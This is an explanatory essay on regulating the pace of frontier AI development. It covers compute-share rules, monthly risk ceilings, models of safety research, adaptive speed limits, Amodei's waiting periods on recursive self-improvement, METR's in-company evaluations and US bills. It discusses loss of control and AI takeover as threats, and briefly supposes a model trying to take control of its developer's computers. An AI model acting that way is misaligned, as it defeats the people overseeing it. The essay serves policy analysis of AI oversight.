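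The minimum shares leave only 5% of computing power for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25% set aside for safety research, so a company that used that share to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its rivals. Auditors therefore would not have to decide what counts as safety research.

Only the monthly risk limit depends directly on danger. Lifland and colleagues consider it the best option if a government can run it well, because companies could advance quickly when they had a strong safety case. Companies would also have a reason to choose a safer algorithm even if it were ten times less efficient. But the risk assessments would be subjective, which makes the limit more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

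A limit of 1% a month is also less strict than it sounds. A company that stayed at the limit for a year would create a risk of about 11%, and three such companies would together create a risk of about 30%.

### When both promises can hold

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the period between an AI that can do all software engineering and one that beats top human experts at nearly every mental task. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of control over AI. The laboratory's computing power doubles every six months, with half going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

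The danger has two sources. State hazard comes from running the current model, and it builds up every month. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model, and it depends on how far the laboratory advances rather than how fast. Slowing down therefore leaves the total step hazard unchanged and adds state hazard, because the laboratory spends longer with each model. Delay can still reduce the risk if safety research makes good use of the time. The knowledge it produces, S, lowers both kinds of hazard:

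hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. Gan assumes that knowledge about today's models protects later ones equally well.

Gan's example limits the combined hazard to 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Its deadline requires each level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

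Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would carry a state hazard of 2.82 a month, or a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. That is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. The laboratory has 30 months, the 18 it needs at full speed plus the 12 extra months the deadline allows.

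If safety research is only 57% as productive as Gan assumes, reaching the ceiling takes all 30 months. If it is any less productive, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. The deadline would then require a laboratory to build the next model while the ceiling forbade it, so a government should decide in advance which of the two it would break.

Even 57% may not be enough, because a laboratory that put everything into safety for 30 months would never build the final model. The calculation can show that a laboratory cannot keep both promises, but not that it can.

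Each halving of the ceiling adds the same amount of time, and even making it ten times stricter adds just under ten months. The next table applies Gan's formula to other ceilings and to a lower starting risk, keeping Gan's assumption about how productive safety research is.

| Ceiling per company, per month | Minimum months of safety work if the full-speed risk is 75% | If it is 25% |
|---|---|---|
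| 1.6% | 17.2 | 10.5 |
| 1% | 19.3 | 12.6 |
| 0.1% | 29.1 | 22.4 |

All six fit within 30 months. But at a 75% starting risk, the 0.1% ceiling cannot be met if safety research is 4% less productive than assumed.

### Learn first, then replay

Gan also describes a policy that does keep both promises. For the first 12 months, the laboratory stops capability research and puts all its computing power into safety. It then follows the full-speed path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so the same capability research needs only 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, and the other 87.5% goes to safety.

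This policy works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At exactly 69%, it leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed example. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, and they get nothing for the first 30 months.

If a regulator can rule out lower values of productivity, the promises become much cheaper to keep.

| Lowest productivity the regulator can't rule out (assumed value = 1) | Can it promise both limits? | Cheapest learn-first policy, in services lost over five years |
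|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | None works |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Unknown | None works |
| 0.69 | Yes | 13% |
| 1 | Yes | 4.1% |

In the last row, the laboratory does only safety work for 7.5 months and then gives customers 39% of its computing power. Customers still lose about half of the services they would have received in the first two years.

The biggest practical weakness of the learn-first policy is that it assumes computing power keeps doubling regardless of what the laboratory earns. In practice, customers help pay for data centres, so a company with no sales for two and a half years would need a government or very patient investors to keep building them. Without that growth in computing power, the replay would take up far more than 12.5% of what the company has.

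The learn-first policy also depends on early knowledge staying useful. At the assumed productivity, it fails if half of that knowledge no longer applies by the time the final model arrives.

In the main example, a 12-month pause at the start, with capability research's share moved to safety, lowers the risk to 15%, and no later start does better. If safety research instead becomes three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge is lost, the best pause starts after 9.2 months, but it lowers the risk only to 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. This slightly supports Bostrom's advice to build quickly and pause late, but a late pause can come after the laboratory has already exceeded the ceiling.

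### How much rests on guesses

Nearly every number above depends on inputs that Gan calls judgments rather than estimates. The 18 months, the 75% risk, the year of permitted delay and the judgment that a regime of outside risk assessment would cut the risk to 40% all come from the AI Futures Project. Gan treats that cut as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and works backwards from it to calculate that safety research, at its usual 5% share, removes 8.3% of the remaining hazard each month.

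If the same regime cut the risk only to 60%, Gan's method would give a minimum of about 32 months of safety work to reach the same ceiling. Only 30 months are available, so the two promises could no longer both be kept.

Gan set the ceiling of 1.6% per company at the level where a laboratory that slows just enough to stay below it uses exactly the 12 months allowed. A government that copied this figure would be adopting a number Gan chose to fit the deadline rather than one based on an independent judgment about acceptable danger.

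A promise to respect the ceiling also offers little protection on its own. A combined hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The learn-first policy does far better because it stays well below the ceiling most of the time. A government that wants to limit total risk should set a limit for the whole period. Keeping the total below 10% over 30 months would limit each of three companies to an average risk of only about 0.12% a month.

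### Fixing computing power instead of risk

Most of the AI Futures options regulate how companies use their computers. If the government fixes the share of computing that goes to each use, the arrival dates no longer depend on how well safety research goes, but the risk still does. Under a ceiling on monthly risk, the delay depends on safety research instead. A laboratory that slowed only enough to stay under Gan's ceiling would need a delay of 25 months if safety research were half as productive as assumed, and 52 months if it were a quarter as productive.

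Gan compares the rules under ten versions of how safety research might work, some with danger that continues after the final model arrives.

| Rule | Change in the risk of catastrophe, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power | Falls by 15 to 71 |
| Pause, with capability research's share moved to safety | Falls by 21 to 68 |
| Lag on research models | From a rise of 12 to a fall of 36 |
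| Ceiling | From a rise of 24 to a fall of 74 |

A ceiling can raise the total risk because a laboratory that slows down only when it reaches the limit may spend years with a dangerous model. Three years at Gan's ceiling would carry an 83% risk. The minimum shares and the pause are more reliable because they move computing power into safety early, while the models are still fairly harmless.

None of these rules helps much if safety research achieves nothing. In that case the minimum shares raise the risk by 5.4 points and the lag raises it by 16.8. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers it by 4.7 points, but only because the laboratory resumes with more computing power and gets through the later, more dangerous models faster. Anyone who thinks fast progress is itself dangerous would expect the pause to raise the risk, which is the overhang problem that worried Bostrom.

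### Choosing a rule by its worst regret

If a regulator can't say how likely each version of safety research is, it can't calculate the average risk under each rule. Minimax regret, the method that gave four tightening steps in an earlier example, doesn't need those probabilities. A rule's regret under a given version is the extra risk it leaves compared with the best rule for that version. The regulator picks the rule whose largest regret across the versions is smallest.

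The numbers in this example are invented.

| Rule | Risk if safety research works well | Risk if it works poorly | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 50% | 58% | 40 points |
| Short pause | 15% | 60% | 5 points |
| Long pause | 10% | 70% | 12 points |

Minimax regret favours the short pause. A regulator who looked only at the worst outcome would choose no pause, because 58% is the lowest figure in the third column. That would save 2 points if safety research works poorly but give up 35 if it works well, a bad trade unless the regulator is nearly certain that it works poorly.

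The method has two serious drawbacks. It ignores what the regulator knows about the probabilities, so it picks the short pause even for someone who is 90% sure that safety research works well and would have a lower average risk with the long one. The result can also depend on rules that nobody would choose. Adding an extremely long pause with risks of 2% and 90% raises the largest regret for the short pause to 13 points and leaves it at 12 for the long one, so the method switches to the long pause.

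In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) applies minimax regret to 13 versions of safety research. The regulator has to fix the shares of computing power before learning which version is true. Under the rule, customers can lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and the rule must meet the 12-month deadline in every version.

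In the ten versions where safety work doesn't also make AI more capable, fixing the rule in advance makes the outcome barely worse. The chosen rule comes within 0.15 percentage points of the best fixed rule for someone who knows which version is true, and within 0.28 points at every service budget Gan tried. Each rule uses the same amount of the service budget and causes the same delay in all ten versions, and the ranking of the rules that fit the budget hardly changes.

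The regret is larger when safety research also speeds up capability research. It reaches 5.9 points if customers can use all the computing power freed when development finishes. A rule then harms customers less than the regulator expected, so the regulator could have required more safety. In these tests, learning whether safety work improves capabilities was more valuable than learning whether safety research is weak.

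A regulator can commit to a modest rule with little regret and still face a risk above 50%, if the AI Futures Project is right about the starting risk. When the regulator knows how safety research works, the best fixed rule within this budget raises the safety share from 5% to about 15% and lowers the risk from 75% to about 58%. Doing more of the safety work early lowers it to 51%. The learn-first policy lowers it to 8%, but customers give up about 35 times as much.

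Gan also considers whether the computing power should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers delays nothing, while taking it from capability research gives safety work more time but postpones the benefits of better models. In the main example, customers are the better source if they can use more than about 64% of all computing power once development is finished, but capability research is the better source if it starts with more than 64% of the total. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, which suggests that capability research should give up the computing power. However, that figure includes safety work and free users, so capability research's share may be below 64%.

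### Can anyone measure a monthly risk?

In Gan's models, a regulator can observe the hazard. Carlsmith distinguishes the ability to evaluate risk from the ability to restrain development, and a risk limit requires both.

The main critic is Westover (2026), whose *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* appeared on the AI Futures Project's own blog. Westover considers a scheme in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover thinks nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while under heavy pressure to let companies continue, so dangerous development could carry on with the auditors' approval.

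Westover also objects that judging only deployments would miss other dangers, such as the theft of a company's algorithms, and would start the slowdown too late. These objections are good against a check before deployment but weaker against the ceiling in the August proposal, which is meant to limit all the existential risk a company creates in a month. The objection about unprincipled judgments applies to both the check and the ceiling.

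Suppose five assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 2% and 10%. The median, 0.5%, is below a 1% ceiling, but the average, 2.6%, is well above it. Whether the company had to stop would depend on which one the rule used, and a company that could pick its own assessor would pick the one who said 0.1%. Experience wouldn't settle the disagreement quickly. A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 99% if the true monthly risk is 0.1% and 89% if it is 1%, so it is hardly evidence for either.

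The estimates would also go out of date quickly. On Gan's full-speed path, the hazard crosses the ceiling after 13.1 months and reaches 24 times the ceiling by month 18, so it doubles about once a month. An assessment that took two months would understate the hazard by a factor of about four by the time it was finished.

A government can start slowing companies down before it has precise risk estimates. If every serious assessor puts the risk above 1%, the government can enforce a 1% ceiling without deciding whose estimate is right. Westover thinks recent security incidents are already enough evidence that full speed is unsafe. Precision matters more for deciding when to stop slowing companies down, because some assessors' estimates will probably still be above the limit when others are far below it.

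Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, accepts that contested judgments are probably unavoidable, given the state of risk assessment. Lifland still wants the government to be able to block models, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work in the public interest. This is a reasonable argument for having someone other than the company decide, but a weaker one for writing the 1% monthly limit into law, since a regulator can have the power to block a model without claiming to know its monthly risk.

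A law could also specify the size of the harm. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports on a draft proposal from Anthropic with a threshold of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. People can agree more easily on what counts as 50 deaths than on what counts as existential risk, but someone would still have to judge how likely a model is to cause those deaths.

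Westover would rather restrict things that auditors can observe. Westover suggests stopgaps such as a six-month lag on models used for AI research and a cap on research computing power at 10% of what companies spend on it overall at the end of 2026, or even at zero. Westover would then seek an international ban until there is a science of building powerful AI safely. This makes the restriction easier to enforce, but someone will later have to make the hard judgment of whether the science is good enough to end the ban.

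Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the observable version in more detail. Companies would log every job on their chips, classify each by whether it improves capabilities, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capability research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay an AI-driven surge in progress by about a year. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

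Research is hard to classify because some safety work also improves capabilities, and Larsen and Dean admit that there are many edge cases. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic method wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company that reported using 15% might really be using 21%. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, its research would be about 18% faster than the auditor believed. That error is tolerable compared with the hundredfold spread among the five assessors.

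## Waiting periods and outside evaluators: holding a company to its rule

Auditors can check how a company divides its computing power only while the company has to follow a rule about it. Whoever makes a rule today may have good reason to drop it later, and others take that into account when they plan. When the EU postponed its high-risk AI duties six days before the first ones began, it rewarded the companies that hadn't prepared. Companies will have more reason to delay preparing for the next deadline it sets.

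A time-consistent rule doesn't have this weakness, because its author would always have reason to keep it. Such a rule is especially useful for AI because a company can usually rewrite its own policy and a government can usually change the law.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo look for a rule like this for a company whose technology may turn out to be dangerous. The company gets more of the gains than society does, or bears less of the harm, so it accepts more risk than society would. It also knows at least as much as the regulator. In each period it chooses how far to scale the technology up, and it cannot scale it back down. Both the company and the regulator learn from wider use, which reveals harms, and from waiting, because some harms take time to appear.

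The proposed solution is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it were in charge, given what it knows so far. That level becomes the cap, and the company may choose any level up to it.

Suppose a system can run at 0, 1 or 10 units for two years. Each unit brings society a benefit of 1 a year if the system is safe and a harm of 4 a year if it is dangerous. The probability that it is dangerous is 30%. Running even one unit for a year reveals whether the system is dangerous.

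| Plan | Expected result for society | For a company that bears a tenth of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units at once | −10 | 11.6 |
| 1 unit for a year, then 10 if it is safe | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| 0 units for a year, then 10 if it is safe, provided that waiting alone reveals the danger | 7 | 7 |

The company would choose 10 units at once. The regulator should cap the company at 1 unit in the first year, or at 0 if waiting alone has more than about a 76% chance of revealing the danger. In the second year, the cap should rise to 10 if the system has proved safe and otherwise stay the same.

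Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this cap gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately learns and however much extra risk it likes to take. If the company goes up to the cap, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If the company stays below it, the company has probably seen something worrying, which should worry society even more because society is less willing to take risks. No rule can guarantee more, because the company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't.

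Other rules give the same guarantee, but the regulator would not keep to them. For example, it could use the same cap and pay companies a bonus for reaching it. Once companies were scaling up, the regulator would want to cancel the bonus, because a company with bad news would be more likely to stop early without it. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, if the number of possible scales is finite, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best guarantee.

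They describe three ways a rule can fail this test. A company that knows the regulator may change its mind can speed up or slow down to influence the next rule. The regulator may learn that some of the outcomes it was guarding against can't happen. Or the technology may have grown so much that carrying out the original plan no longer makes sense.

Fixed schedules fail easily. Suppose the regulator in the example promises to allow 10 units in the second year whatever happens. If the system turns out to be dangerous, the regulator will want to break the promise, because keeping it would mean a loss of 40 instead of 4. It will also want to break a promise to hold the system at 1 unit for both years if the system turns out to be safe.

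Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the limit should be, who should set it or how to enforce it. Their regulator also starts with an estimate of the probability of danger, and the guarantee doesn't protect against errors in that estimate. If the probability in the example is 10% instead of 30%, the best cap in the first year is 10 units. So experts who disagree about the danger of AI would still disagree about the limit. The model also has only one company, so it can't show whether a regulator would keep a limit while a foreign rival was catching up.

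### Whether learning favours speed

Economists have reached opposite conclusions about how fast to adopt a new technology because they make different assumptions about how society learns of its dangers. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, regardless of how widely it uses the technology. Waiting then provides the information without the risk, which favours slower adoption. Joshua Gans (2025) assumes that people learn about harms only by using the technology, which generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it.

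Both are plausible for different AI risks. Wide use is a good way to find out that a model gives bad medical advice, which society can correct, but a bad way to find out that a model will try to take control of its developer's computers. Laboratory tests could reveal that danger earlier, so a waiting period is most useful if the company spends it testing.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, show why the limit must be hard. If a regulator only taxes development, a company may grow a little more optimistic each month that passes without a disaster, and can stay just optimistic enough to continue when a regulator with the same information would stop. In the worst case, society's losses have no upper bound. They also find that a limit should move only when the regulator's own beliefs change. A regulator therefore shouldn't raise the limit because a company says its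 model is safe, unless it has good reason to believe the company.

### Amodei's waiting periods

In his November essay, Amodei proposes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. He sees it as a spectrum, from models writing code for filtering data, as they have for years, to a model building its successor with no human intervention or understanding. He thinks the latter may soon be possible and would be dangerous for any company to do.

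To draw a line between the two, Amodei wants a law requiring a company to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has begun testing a 14-day wait for each model that advances the frontier of capabilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen this wait over time.

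| Limit | What ends it | Who can extend it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day trial | The calendar | Anthropic |
| Proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days | The calendar | A qualified agency |
| Anthropic's delay in training its next model | A date in January, if Anthropic is satisfied with its progress | Anthropic |
| Proposed government power to block models above certain capability thresholds | Matching improvements in safety and security | The government |

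Both waiting periods use a time criterion, so a company doesn't have to find anything reassuring before they end, although other rules might still restrict the model. They are easy to check because an auditor only has to compare the date a model finished training with the date researchers began using it. The agency in Amodei's proposal could lengthen the wait based on evidence, but he doesn't mention a power to shorten it, so in Koh and Sanguanmoo's terms the wait adapts in only one direction.

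*Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders replied within hours, calling for "evolving limits" on how smart AI becomes relative to people. A company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. This ties the limit to the danger, but it brings back the difficulty of deciding what counts as sufficient.

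Anthropic's delay in training its next model shows the same difficulty. According to The Straits Times, the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. That is useful work, but the number can't show that Anthropic is ready to continue, because nobody knows how many issues remain.

### How much delay a wait buys

Amodei calls the waiting period "a control rod", after the rods that slow a nuclear reaction. The comparison is fair because a fixed wait slows a company more when its models are improving faster. Suppose AI's help doubles a company's research speed at regular intervals. The table shows how much slower the company works if its researchers can use each new model only after the waiting period.

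| Research speed doubles every | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 3% slower | 11% slower | 16% slower |
| 90 days | 10% slower | 37% slower | 50% slower |
| 30 days | 28% slower | 75% slower | 88% slower |

Even so, the total delay would be modest. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimated how long each wait would delay an AI that fully automates AI research and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

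| Wait | Automated AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days, or 60 to 90 in Lifland's estimates | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The delays are short because researchers keep using the best older model, which is only slightly behind. All these estimates rely on the same project's modelling, so their rough agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland also assumes, generously, that the wait covers every small improvement to a model. If it covered only major releases, a company could avoid much of the wait by upgrading its research models a little at a time.

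Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to make AI safer. A 60-day wait adds about a third of a year. At that ratio, adding a full year would take a wait of nearly six months.

Lifland thinks the six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model is even less useful, because the company's other research continues. In the project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Amodei may still be right that the delay is substantial for Anthropic, since six weeks can greatly affect its sales while barely changing when dangerous AI arrives.

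### Objections from both sides

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He calculates that if an AI that Anthropic can't stop is six model generations away, six 14-day waits would delay it by 84 days. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay that.

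The sum is a reasonable rough estimate, but Häggström's main disagreement with Amodei is about whether anyone should be building such an AI at all. If continuing is likely to end in extinction, almost any wait is too short. If the risk can be made very small, as Amodei believes, a wait that companies will keep is more useful than a longer one they will abandon. A 14-day wait does Anthropic little harm, so the company has little reason to break it. It would have much more reason to break a unilateral 90-day wait, because its rivals are rarely more than a few months behind.

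Lifland's position is between these two. He welcomes waiting periods and thinks the 14-day trial is good practice, but he wants longer ones. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years, longer than America's lead over China will last. So he wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

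The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), whom an earlier section calls thezvi, makes a broader criticism in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei calls the pressure on other companies to copy Anthropic's good practices a "race to the top". Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's "top" is still woefully inadequate, so getting others to meet it does not justify encouraging them to race towards superintelligence. He agrees with Amodei that federal law should leave states free to set stricter rules and should not weaken companies' liability for harm.

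David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects for the opposite reason. Axios reported in December that he called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company is shaping regulation to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic already does much of what it wants the law to require, and mandatory audits would burden smaller competitors more. But the waiting period would mainly restrict whichever company had the most capable model, which is often Anthropic. A company trying to escape regulation would also be unlikely to ask for stricter state laws and full liability on top of federal rules.

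### What the evaluators can see and say

A company could claim to observe its waiting period while its researchers quietly used the new model. Scientific American quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubts that Anthropic's call to slow down is genuine and suspects Amodei wants to continue at full speed.

Amodei's answer is to let outsiders work inside the company. Nolan (2026) reported the promise in September in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. The evaluators are to check whether Anthropic follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's reports on its own models already run to hundreds of pages, but he concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario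 Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

The first of these evaluators come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering four organisations. The terms below come from the two companies' announcements.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed for each |
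| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto a report | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request a delay |

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

Comparing outside evaluators to bank supervisors makes the evaluators look more powerful than they are. A bank supervisor usually works for the state, can demand documents by law, and can have the bank ordered to change what it does. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. It can publish its conclusions, but it can't make the company act on them.

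For its first long assessment, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for 11 weeks from 12 August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

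Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the kinds of important evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that much of the evidence is missing, but they can't check the conclusions METR drew from it.

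### A doubling, and a threshold met in advance

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's main measure is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

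The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would exaggerate the recent improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The estimate also gives little information about messier work with no clear right answer.

METR guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without that help. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. That is a serious possibility, but one company's benchmark scores over a single year are weak evidence for when it would happen.

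Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research also requires progress to be about twice as fast. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic considered a figure above 2 plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

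METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this review and its assessment on 5 November.

Five days later, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based the claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this, which is sensible when deciding whether to add safeguards, since waiting for proof would delay them. But forecasts would be a poor basis for removing safeguards, because a company could then loosen them by predicting that progress was about to slow.

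### Could evaluators certify a loosening?

METR has already shown that it can judge a company's conclusion separately from the evidence for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had only had that evidence. It agreed partly because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do such research.

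That is close to the judgment needed before loosening a restriction, but the evaluators would need more than they have now, above all a written criterion and a method of analysis chosen before anyone saw the results. Suppose Anthropic could drop some safeguards once METR was confident that progress was less than twice as fast as before. If the interval stayed as wide as it is now, the central estimate would have to fall from 1.9 to about 1.4 before the top of the interval was below 2. Other methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so a company that could choose the method after seeing the results might pass without changing anything.

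Evaluators would also need enough time. METR's assessment took 11 weeks (77 days), so a similar one couldn't fit into Anthropic's 14-day wait but might just fit into the proposed 60 to 90 days. The law could therefore require evaluators to report before the wait ends and keep the model out of research until they approve it. They would have to test the new model itself, since a report on its predecessor would already be out of date.

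Redaction is a bigger problem for loosening restrictions than for tightening them. Acting on a warning based on secret evidence usually takes money and time, but removing a safeguard on secret evidence could kill people if the evaluators are wrong, and no outsider can catch the mistake. One solution is for a regulator to read the unredacted report. That would also suit an adaptive speed limit, which should depend on what the regulator knows.

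Finally, evaluators would need to be able to reject a request without losing their access. Suppose half of all requests to loosen a safeguard are safe, and evaluators approve 95% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. An approved request is then about 90% likely to be safe. If evaluators fear losing access and approve 40% of the unsafe ones, the figure falls to about 70%. A legal right of access, as Amodei proposes, would make that fear less likely, particularly if companies couldn't choose their evaluators.

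### The bills in Congress

None of this is law in the United States. By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares them. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

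| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

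The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend, because the government could set a speed limit and would have its own people inside the companies to inform it. Government evaluators would also depend less on a company's goodwill than METR does. Approval under the MONITOR Act would come too late to control self-improvement, since a company can use a model in its own research for months before releasing it.

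The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is its timetable, because most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Anthropic keeps improving its models at the rate METR estimated, it will make as much progress in that time as it would have made in about three years at the old rate.
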